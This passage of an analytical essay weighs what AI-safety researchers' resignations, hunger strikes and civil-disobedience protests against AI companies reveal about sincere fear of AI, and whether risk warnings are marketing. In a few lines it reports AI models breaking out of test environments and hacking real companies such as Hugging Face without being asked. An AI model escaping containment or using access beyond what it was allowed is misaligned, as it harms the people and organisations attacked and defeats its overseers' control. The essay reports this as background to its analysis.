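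The dates are also uncertain. TechSpot reports that Coxon joined Anthropic in July 2026, which would mean he had been there for ten weeks at most and was still nearly four months or more from vesting. He left with no Anthropic shares on either account, but his own makes the sacrifice look more striking, because two months is a short wait for a large payment. Axios gives no value for the shares, and its only source for what he gave up is Coxon himself.

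His next steps are easier to check. He said he was leaving the industry altogether, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Having just quit himself, he also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Who left | What they gave up | What they kept or gained | Evidence of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
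| Hinton (Google, 2023) | A post late in his career | His reputation and freedom to speak | His own account |
| Leike (OpenAI, 2024) | Joint leadership of a safety team | A similar job at Anthropic | Both moves are public, his share terms aren't |
| Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) | Nothing in the end, but he risked $1.7 million | His equity and the right to criticise OpenAI | Company documents and OpenAI's reversal |
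| Sharma (Anthropic, 2026) | A job in AI safety | Time for other work | His public letter |
| Benton (Anthropic, 2026) | A job in AI safety | A job at METR | His own account |
| Coxon (Anthropic, 2026) | His job and unvested Anthropic equity | OpenAI equity and a huge audience | His word to Axios |
| Robinson (OpenAI, 2026) | His job leading safety reports | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | Press reports of his departure |

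### Doubts about Coxon's motives and timing

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, first accepted Coxon's story and then changed his mind. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". But he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry with his opinions already formed and timed his departure for effect, with help from an organised movement.

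The movement he means is effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them regard AI as a threat to humanity's future. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. He adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of the movement's work. Goertzel attributes this figure to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but admits that it is "online gossip at this point" because the records no longer seem to be public.

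If all of this is true, it makes Coxon look more sincere, because he has been fairly consistent: he already feared AI in 2021 and gave up shares over it in 2026. But it undermines the popular story that he was an ordinary engineer who became frightened when he saw what his company was building. If Coxon would have been alarmed whatever he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic, his alarm is not new evidence about what is happening there.

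It also makes it harder to explain why, if he feared AI before he joined the industry, he spent three years making it more powerful. Goertzel thinks he was following the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, to take a job at a leading AI company and change it from the inside. Coxon himself told TIME that he "definitely" regretted the work, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier and it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that things may well go wrong.

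Other sceptics focused on the launch. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that they found The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his own post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, in which journalists see a story early and agree when to publish it, and says anyone who leaves with a message would do the same. He found the claims about funding weaker, and wrote on 13 September that nobody had answered them.

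Obsolete, a newsletter about the politics of AI, rejected the idea of a hidden campaign, arguing that no fake grassroots effort could get 100 million views in a day. If one could, it added, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This is a good reply to the claim that Coxon's supporters bought his audience, but it doesn't show that the launch was spontaneous, because friends can help launch a post that strangers then spread.

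Coxon's careful planning of his announcement isn't evidence that he was pretending, since someone who thinks humanity is in danger has good reason to plan one carefully. The planning does show that he expected an audience, and a pretender might also have given up his unvested shares to get one. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like Kokotajlo's at the AI Futures Project. He had Kokotajlo's example to follow, but Kokotajlo could not have known when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement that he would go on to have such a career.

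Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his first shares. Someone who cared mostly about money would have waited, so the timing is strong evidence against greed. It is much weaker evidence against a wish for fame. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to go public as early as mid-October, and the press was already running many stories about AI systems escaping control, so someone who cared mostly about attention might also have resigned when he did.

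The journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed Coxon's intervention as "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon replied that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives have said in public about extinction. Forlini (2026) made the more practical objection that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", though he did not say who would impose it or how.

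Coxon's claims were also narrower than the reaction to them might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He could therefore describe the pressure from his time at Anthropic, but the misconduct was a prediction.

### Why one resignation reached 100 million people

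Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune, compared how many views three of these warnings drew on X. Leike's post drew 6.1 million, Sharma's about 1 million in roughly two days, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. By 13 September, paddo put Coxon's total at 169 million, about 28 times Leike's.

Most people who responded to Coxon's post could not have known about the equity he gave up. Axios published its story about 23 hours after the post, which by then had more than 115 million views, at least two-thirds of the total it had reached by 13 September. Readers did know that he had quit his job, because he said so in his first sentence, but that didn't set him apart from Leike and Sharma, who had also quit.

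By 15 September the forfeited equity had become part of the standard account, and Goertzel included it when he summarised the version "that went around". The sacrifice may have helped persuade people who looked into Coxon later, but it can't explain why they had heard of him.

Paddo argues that Coxon's warning drew attention because his colleagues supported it. When people had resigned with warnings before, he says, those who stayed kept quiet, but this time Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed the main claims. Axios also wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". The timing is consistent with this. The timestamps encoded in X's post numbers show that Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's post and Marks about six hours after it. But Hubinger may have replied because the post was already spreading.

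Support from people who stayed also addresses a doubt about motives that a resignation can't. A critic can say that Coxon warned people to become famous, but Hubinger risked trouble with his employer by agreeing and had no new career to launch. One hidden motive is unlikely to explain both men's behaviour. Paddo and Lichtenberg list Benton as another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, but Benton had left about two weeks earlier, so he was not among those who stayed.

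Lichtenberg gives more weight to the public mood. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. Polls turned against data centres in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In July, OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini also points to that attack, public anxiety and Hubinger's reply.

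Someone who is angry about an electricity bill may enjoy sharing a post that makes AI companies look reckless, whether or not she expects AI to kill her. Such anger could explain many of the views, so the number of views doesn't show how many people believed Coxon.

Benton left Anthropic less than two weeks before Coxon, in the same public mood and after the same attack, but his departure drew so little notice that Fortune still described him as an Anthropic researcher on 10 September. The mood alone therefore can't explain the attention Coxon received. But Benton had planned to explain his decision later and did so only after Coxon's post, so the two men also differed in how publicly they left.

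Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. An early burst of sharing, perhaps caused by X's algorithm, can decide which of two similar posts becomes famous. Cascades can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so 100 million views don't make Coxon's warning more credible than Sharma's.

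The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people start to admit an opinion they already held privately when they see others do so. This would make the replies from Anthropic's staff informative, because each person is revealing a view of their own, whereas strangers who share the post because everyone else is sharing it reveal almost nothing.

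Too many things changed at once to measure how much each contributed. Still, the order of events is strong evidence against the forfeited equity as the cause, and Benton's quiet exit is evidence against the public mood as the sole cause. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that early support from respected insiders reached a public already hostile to the industry.

### The call to leave

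On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave the frontier companies.

He began with the excuses that had let him continue his own research for years. He calls this motivated reasoning, or accepting an argument because one wants its conclusion to be true. He writes that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made "the cognitive dissonance" too much to bear, because AI had advanced much further than he had assumed and nobody knew how to control it. He warns readers that an intelligent person can keep finding reasons to stay for a long time.

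Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and he grants that access to information and resources is a real reason to stay. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is failing to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the claim that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use such a system morally. In his view, none of the companies is ready to build it safely, and governments are unlikely to regulate it in time.

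These arguments support the view that the companies are dangerous, but they don't show that a particular researcher would make the world safer by leaving. That depends on what happens to her work when she goes and on what she does instead. Bengio suggests she could join an organisation like his own non-profit, LawZero, which he says lacks only time and "people like you". His letter is therefore partly a recruitment appeal, which gives him an interest in the outcome but also makes his advice more practical, since a researcher who fears AI is more likely to resign if she has somewhere useful to go.

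Bengio has spent his career at a university and has never had to give up a frontier company's shares. If the solar campaign is a guide, Coxon's and Benton's example may influence their former colleagues more than his letter does.

### The case for staying

Those who stay have mostly defended the decision briefly. Hubinger wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best", but admitted that it isn't clearly on track to solve the problem. Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Benton gives a fuller account of his former colleagues' thinking. He says many want to do what is right but feel trapped, because "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

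The argument about replacements is more convincing for some jobs than for others. If a safety researcher can delay the release of a model that fails her tests, and her successor would approve it, her leaving makes the world more dangerous. A pretraining researcher like Coxon has fewer chances to act on his conscience, because a careful person and a careless one may make a model equally capable. If the company can easily replace him with someone just as skilled, his staying won't make it any safer, though his leaving won't slow it down much.

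This is a problem for Bengio, because the people most likely to answer his call are the ones whose replacements would be worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a model that had failed its safety tests. If 30 of them leave and only three of their replacements would refuse, the company has 13 objectors left. Managers could ignore 13 much more easily than 40. Those who leave would have to achieve enough elsewhere to make up for the loss.

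Obsolete gives a reason to think that staff have influence. AI researchers are scarce, so companies can't risk alienating them. Its author believes this is why OpenAI was fairly open about the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. If he is right, staff have influence because they might leave, and a researcher whom everyone expects to stay whatever happens has much less of it.

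Information is also valuable only if somebody uses it. An employee who sees a dangerous result can warn her managers or, within the limits of her contract, the public. Benton came to think that outsiders needed to see more, because a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He left partly to work on independent checks. But METR and similar groups depend on companies for access, which will be easier to get if some people inside want them to have it.

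Coxon describes a less hopeful reason for staying. He says most of the "many" colleagues he talked to before he left agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. He attributes their staying to "this atmosphere of almost resignation", in which they accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. He also told Axios that people sometimes justified pressing ahead with what seemed to him "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

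This account comes from a man who had just rejected their reasoning, and he may have made it sound weaker than it was. Still, Benton independently describes people who are "terrified" of what they are building and feel unable to stop. Bengio quotes Coxon's remark and answers it with a sentence Altman had used at the UN Security Council: "We have a choice in front of us."

A fatalist may do the same work as someone who stays to do good. But the fatalist doesn't claim to be reducing the danger much, so he can't justify his work by the influence he gains from staying. He could say that his leaving would make no difference, which is a reason not to bother leaving but a poor reason to help with the work.

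### What the choice reveals when both sides accept the risk

Hubinger and Coxon may well have the same probability of disaster in mind, but Hubinger has stayed and Coxon has left. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Coxon thinks there is "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong".

A rough calculation shows how two such people can end up on opposite sides. Eight billion people are alive today. If a researcher's presence at a company lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, she saves 8,000 lives on average, and if it raises the probability by the same amount, 8,000 more people die on average. To someone who thinks this way, her salary and shares matter very little. The decision to stay or leave depends on whether her effect is slightly good or slightly bad, and nobody can measure an effect that small.

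When someone who resigns and someone who stays both accept the danger, their choices mainly reflect what they think about their own influence. They may also disagree about ethics, and neither difference shows who is more frightened. For example, someone who believes it is wrong to help build a thing that might kill everyone would leave even if she expected a worse person to take her job.

Leaving is still better evidence of fear than staying, as the earlier example of quitting before vesting showed. Some who stay think they are helping, and some are fatalists. Others, as Coxon says of many at OpenAI, are there "just for money" or haven't thought about the stakes.

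Other evidence can help tell them apart. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger "means it", because he took up this research nearly ten years ago, well before anyone could get rich from the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Someone who chose this field when it offered little money or fame probably did so because he was worried. Benton has also left the company, so he has less reason than a current employee to flatter it. But he is vouching for a former boss, and he can speak only about whether Hubinger believes in the danger, not whether he is right to stay.

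The weak point in a stayer's reasoning is therefore her estimate of her own influence. Bengio protected his career by telling himself that the danger was remote. An employee in 2026 who has seen AI systems break out of their tests may find that hard to believe, but she can easily believe that her team would be worse without her. No evidence is likely to contradict her, and if she stays long enough she may become rich. She could sincerely fear extinction while her shares distort her other judgements.

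Colleagues could test this by asking what she has changed at the company in the past year and what would make her leave. If she has delayed a release and told her friends in advance which failed test would make her resign, they have something to check. Dario Amodei's response to Coxon gives people much less to check. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" the day after publishing an essay in which he wrote that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo says the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Amodei may sincerely believe that a careful company should stay in the race, but he could have said the same thing if he didn't.

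People who leave can also deceive themselves about their influence. Coxon left work he had come to regret and gained an audience of more than 100 million. He would have had both benefits even if Anthropic had immediately replaced him with someone less worried.

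## Hunger strikes and law-breaking protest

Activists usually have no AI company job or shares to give up, but they can risk their health or liberty. In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other campaigners have broken the law and gone to jail.

### Three fasts in September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would fast until Amodei agreed. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to halt the AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he thought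 he had the right to risk other people's lives.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second fast outside DeepMind's London office. Remmelt (2025) reproduced his opening statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him, reportedly planning to fast for one to three weeks.

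Trazzi announced his fast on X on the evening of 5 September, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID number. He ended it on Thursday 11 September, saying that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. The fast lasted about six days, or seven if both the first and last days count.

Sheremet continued his fast. On 13 September, the thirteenth day of his own fast, Reichstadter coached him on nutrition by video call. Anthropic had not publicly responded. Neither Goldman's later account of Reichstadter's fast nor Trazzi's announcement of his documentary about the London fast mentions a meeting with either chief executive.

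After Trazzi's fast, another group planned to make a similar demand. On 21 March 2026 it was to protest outside AI companies' offices and ask each company to promise to stop if all the others did. According to a notice quoted in the wiki page *Demis Hassabis*, the organisers left DeepMind out because Hassabis had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. That is close to what Trazzi wanted, but he had asked for a public statement, and the notice does not connect Hassabis's agreement with the fast.

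### What a fast reveals

Unlike an employee who forfeits shares once and in private, a hunger striker makes his sacrifice gradually and in public, and he can stop at any meal. Each further day gives onlookers a little more evidence of his determination, because someone who only wanted a photograph in the newspaper could have gone home after the first day.

Biggs (2014), in *When Costs are Benefits*, calls this kind of protest "communicative suffering" and contrasts it with an ordinary strike. Striking workers lose wages unwillingly and would gladly let a wealthy sympathiser make up the loss, whereas a hunger striker who accepted food would end his protest.

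Biggs gives an example that closely resembles the demand that AI-risk advocates prove themselves. In 1918 Gandhi urged locked-out textile workers in Ahmedabad, India, to hold out for higher pay, and had them pledge to die rather than give in. After weeks without wages, some complained that he and another leader "come and go in their car" and ate elegant food while the workers suffered. The next day Gandhi gave up food and cars until the workers won. Their employers agreed to a compromise two days later.

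Gandhi's followers knew they were hungry but doubted whether he would share the hardship he was asking them to bear. He answered that doubt by fasting. Many people who hear a warning about AI doubt the danger itself, and Reichstadter's hunger strike can't settle that. He and Trazzi both cited experts' warnings as their reason for acting, so an onlooker who has already taken those warnings into account learns nothing more about the danger from their fasts.

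A fast is also easier to fake than it looks, because passers-by can't tell whether someone eats at night. Biggs notes that people may accuse hunger strikers of eating in secret. Pretending gets harder as a fast goes on, so a fast of a few days is weaker evidence than one of several weeks. Trazzi's collapse suggests that his fast was real, though the public knew of it mainly from his own post.

Hunger strikers can also gain from their protest. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) announces a 22-minute documentary about the strike and lists The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News among the outlets that covered it. A sceptic could say that Trazzi, a film-maker, gained a subject and an audience, though the risk of fainting makes these rewards a less convincing motive.

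Reichstadter had fasted before, for 14 days in April 2022, to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. That year he also climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. This record makes it more likely that he means what he says about AI, because he has repeatedly suffered for causes he says he believes in. But he has fasted over more than one danger, so his fast over AI is weaker evidence of how he ranks AI among them.

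### Persuading onlookers and pressing a chief executive

A hunger striker may want the public to take a danger seriously or a particular person to do something. These aims can call for different tactics. The public only has to notice the fast and believe it is genuine, but the person it targets has to find refusing worse than giving in.

Historical research gives some support to the second aim. In *Starving for change*, Scanlan, Stoll and Lumm (2008) studied hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 and found that they were typically small, brief and "relatively successful" against the state. They took their cases from The New York Times, The Economist and the news archive Keesing's. Journalists are more likely to report a strike that wins something than one that ends quietly, so the real success rate may be lower.

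Many of the best-known hunger strikers were prisoners. Biggs counts more than 10,000 Irish republicans who used the tactic between 1917 and 1981. A government that holds a starving prisoner must release her, force-feed her, make concessions or let her die in custody. In *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, Biggs reports that either the government or the strikers backed down in the vast majority of cases. A 1913 law let the British government avoid the choice by freeing starving prisoners and rearresting them once they had recovered.

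Anthropic and DeepMind could simply wait, because Reichstadter, Trazzi and Sheremet were free to leave whenever they liked. One forum reader told Trazzi before his hunger strike that DeepMind should ignore him if he wasn't willing to die. If he was willing, the reader thought he would do more good alive and that the company should still ignore him.

Trazzi had chosen a demand that DeepMind could easily meet. Another reader pointed out that a promise to stop if everyone else stopped would require almost nothing of the company, because the others were unlikely to agree, but would give campaigners a publicity victory. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the strikes, objected to the demand for the same reason. He thought the promise would achieve little unless governments made every company stop, so the strikers should have asked the companies to call for that. Both points are sound. A company is more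 likely to reply to an easy demand, but the public learns less from the reply about what the company would do if stopping meant a real sacrifice.

Samin also argued that a hunger strike works by making the person who refuses its demand look like a villain, and that a few outsiders fasting over AI would not have that effect. Trazzi replied that he was not casting Hassabis as a villain and that his demand was reasonable given what Hassabis had said about safety. He was fairly confident that the London strike would do more good than harm, and in January 2026 he offered the documentary as his best evidence. The documentary is useful evidence of what happened, but Trazzi chose what to film and what to leave out.

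One reader thought the protest outside Anthropic looked more like self-harm than legitimate protest, and reported a post about it to the forum's moderators, fearing that others would copy the protest. Another said that members of the same community dismiss protest too quickly. He had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but was very unsure whether that applied to hunger strikes. Several readers who doubted the tactic said they respected the men.

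The strikes influenced people who already shared the strikers' fears. Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter, and Sheremet joined Trazzi, so one fast had led to two more within a week. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met Reichstadter at another protest, told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own. According to Biggs, people who see someone suffer for a cause they support feel grateful, and may then feel obliged to do something themselves.

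Some employees of AI companies already share the protesters' fears. Trazzi argued that Anthropic was a good place for Reichstadter to protest because many of its staff care about safety and would argue about him among themselves. He later said that employees inside DeepMind had supported the London strike. One sceptic on the forum came to view the strike more favourably after reading about Trazzi's conversations with employees, but Samin doubted that the employees had changed their minds about anything. Sympathetic staff may well have agreed with Trazzi before he arrived. If so, the strike found allies but did not persuade them, unless it led them to do something they would not otherwise have done.

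### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI began in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 and now has local chapters around the world. Reichstadter and another activist, Sam Kirchner, were involved in it before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to protest through civil disobedience, or deliberate law-breaking, which PauseAI rejects. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

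An arrest is good evidence of determination, and it is easier to verify than a fast or a private share agreement because courts and jails keep records. In early December 2025, Reichstadter was jailed in San Francisco, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest. Few people would risk jail if they were only pretending to fear AI.

But the authorities can take this signal away. Police in Albany, Georgia, arrested Martin Luther King in 1961, and he told a reporter that he expected to spend Christmas in jail. He left on bail two days later, after hearing of concessions the mayor then denied making. Biggs quotes a Black journalist on how bitterly supporters might react. When a court convicted King some months later, he chose 45 days in jail over a $178 fine. The mayor had someone secretly pay the fine, and King complained publicly about being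 let out. King and the mayor evidently both thought his imprisonment would help his cause.

PauseAI's refusal to break the law doesn't mean its members are less afraid. Elmore's group lobbies members of Congress, who may not want to meet people known for defying court orders. The two organisations can agree on the danger but disagree about how to reduce it, as Coxon and Hubinger may.

In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, has always practised nonviolence and remains committed to it.

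PauseAI had parted from both men by then, and Elmore says it vets volunteers and controls its message tightly to avoid association with extreme views. Even so, after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Goldman profiled PauseAI and Stop AI together, and their critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt cited the November lockdown as a warning sign. But the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server, so reporters would have had questions for PauseAI even if Stop AI had never existed. Stop AI's history made those questions harder to answer, though the news coverage doesn't show how much harder.

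### What radical protest does to support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, which it defines as acts that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The experiments covered causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site.

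In all six studies, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, those who reacted badly to the tactics also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their politics. Feinberg and colleagues attribute this drop in support to weaker social identification, the sense that the protesters are people like oneself. Participants judged the acts immoral, felt less connected to the activists and so identified with them less.

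Activists seem not to expect this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot study of 121 activists in which all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed that doing so would win public support. They may have been judging by their friends' reactions.

James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that such experiments ignore how much attention a protest gets. Every participant reads about the protest, whereas in real life a dramatic act reaches far more people than a quiet one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vigil reaches 1,000 people and wins over 3% of them, gaining 30 supporters, while a blockade reaches 100,000 and wins over 1%, gaining 1,000. But if the blockade puts off 1% of the people it reaches, the movement loses 1,000 supporters. Comparing extreme protest with moderate protest doesn't show which of these happens,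 so researchers would have to compare the blockade with no protest at all.

A group that loses support may still help its more moderate allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one group that either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as dousing meat trucks with blood or throwing stones at the cars of oil company staff. They all then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

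| What participants rated | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate group (climate) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group (climate) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both the moderate group gained only a little support, about 0.14 times the typical spread of answers. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. Participants apparently saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and so identified with them more. The radical group's tactics affected support for the moderates much more than its goals did. An extreme goal, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, did not reliably help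 the moderates.

Other studies find a similar pattern, with some variation. In one experiment in *The Radical Flank*, about a British university's catering (485 people), the presence of radicals raised support for moderates. In a second, about fracking in the United States (455 people), it lowered support for the radicals.

These results suggest that Stop AI's law-breaking could have made PauseAI look reasonable. But Simpson and colleagues warn that their study design favours this outcome, because participants read about two clearly separate groups in quick succession. They suggest that the benefit could shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convince the public that the groups are the same. Newspaper readers could easily confuse PauseAI and Stop AI, because the groups have similar names and fears, and Reichstadter and Kirchner were once involved in both.

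That gives Elmore a practical reason to talk about throwing the founders out. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. But two groups who fear the same thing then spend time criticising each other, which may puzzle people hearing about the danger for the first time.

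### Believing protesters without siding with them

A driver stuck behind a blockade may be certain that the protesters are sincere and still want nothing more to do with them. Disruptive protest probably often has this effect, because the protesters' willingness to face arrest is evidence of sincerity, while the harm they do to strangers makes people identify with them less. Feinberg and colleagues measured the drop in identification. The effect on perceived sincerity is an inference from signalling theory, and it will matter little to a driver who never doubted that the protesters were sincere.

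A hunger striker harms only himself, which gives onlookers less reason to think him immoral, so the results on blocked highways don't show that he loses sympathy. He may still lose it by seeming strange or unwell. Biggs notes that people can dismiss even someone who burns himself to death for a cause as deranged or the dupe of an organisation. The forum reader who saw the fast outside Anthropic as self-harm made a milder criticism of this kind. He doubted Reichstadter's judgement without accusing him of pretending to be afraid. A striker whose judgement people doubt has lost credibility even if everyone believes his fear is real.

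An onlooker's reaction also depends on her existing sympathies. Biggs argues that people are more likely to see a protest as a voluntary sacrifice when they already identify with the protester or think the cause legitimate. An Anthropic engineer who lies awake worrying about her work may think a hunger striker is doing what she lacks the courage to do, while a commuter who has never thought about AI may think he needs a doctor. Both believe that he is frightened, but only the engineer is likely to feel obliged to respond to his fast.

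## The charge that warnings are marketing, and the replies

Guido Reichstadter had nothing to sell when he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, so few people could have suspected him of warning about AI for profit. Executives and employees of AI companies face that suspicion whenever they mention extinction. Some critics say that calling AI dangerous advertises how powerful it is, others that public fear leads to regulation that suits the companies, and others that people who really feared AI would never have built it. If these critics are right, it should show in who gives the warnings, when they give them, and what they are willing to lose.

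### Danger as an advertisement for power

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that warnings can work as advertising because AI companies have spent so much that they must convince investors and customers that their technology is the most powerful in history. Saying that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and customers who believe the warning will also believe the technology can handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio points out that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter with a similar warning in March 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising".

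But it is doubtful that calling AI dangerous makes it sound useful. Someone choosing an email assistant wants it to do as she asks, and people who warn about extinction are saying that AI may not. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Nolan, Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also noted that models from several developers had hacked out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked. A customer who reads these posts learns that the product is powerful, but also that its makers can't reliably control it.

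Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. When AI companies advertise to the public, they apparently prefer to sell convenience.

Investors are a more plausible audience for frightening warnings, because they can profit from a powerful product that makes other people nervous. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public. Axios reports that many people saw it as either "a nightmare communications gaffe or a calculated dose of fear marketing". Marks said he was speaking for himself, which is what we would expect from an employee acting alone, but a company running a campaign could tell its staff to say the same.

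Fear can also cost investors money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $2 trillion if governments leave it alone and $1 trillion if they strictly limit its models. If investors see a 5% chance of strict limits, they should value the company at $1.95 trillion. A frightening warning might make its technology seem 5% more valuable, but the company would still lose value if the warning also raised the chance of strict limits above about 14%. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, so a company that hoped to profit from his warning would have been taking a considerable risk.

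A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to mention catastrophe. American law requires it to tell buyers about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it hides them. A warning in a share prospectus is weak evidence of fear, because even an insincere company would include one. Disclosure rules can't explain Hubinger's post, since lawyers preparing a share sale generally want employees to say less in public.

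### Companies that sell AI without the fear

Defenders of the companies reply that if warnings sold AI, every company would use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that rivals people in all areas. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so the company evidently didn't need warnings from its chief executive to attract investors.

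This is good evidence that a company can sell AI without warnings, but it doesn't show that warnings are useless. Microsoft has plenty of other products, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who builds AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend much more on people believing that their future models will be extraordinary, so these two companies may gain more from sounding dangerous.

If a company uses fear to raise money, it should warn most loudly when it needs money, but for several years the opposite happened. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when OpenAI was one of the best-known companies in the world, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. In October 2024, while Anthropic was trying to raise a lot of money, Dario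 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how good the future could be.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and that Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, so the timing now fits the marketing charge. But it fits sincere alarm just as well, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon's post had just drawn more than 100 million views.

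### Scientists with less to gain

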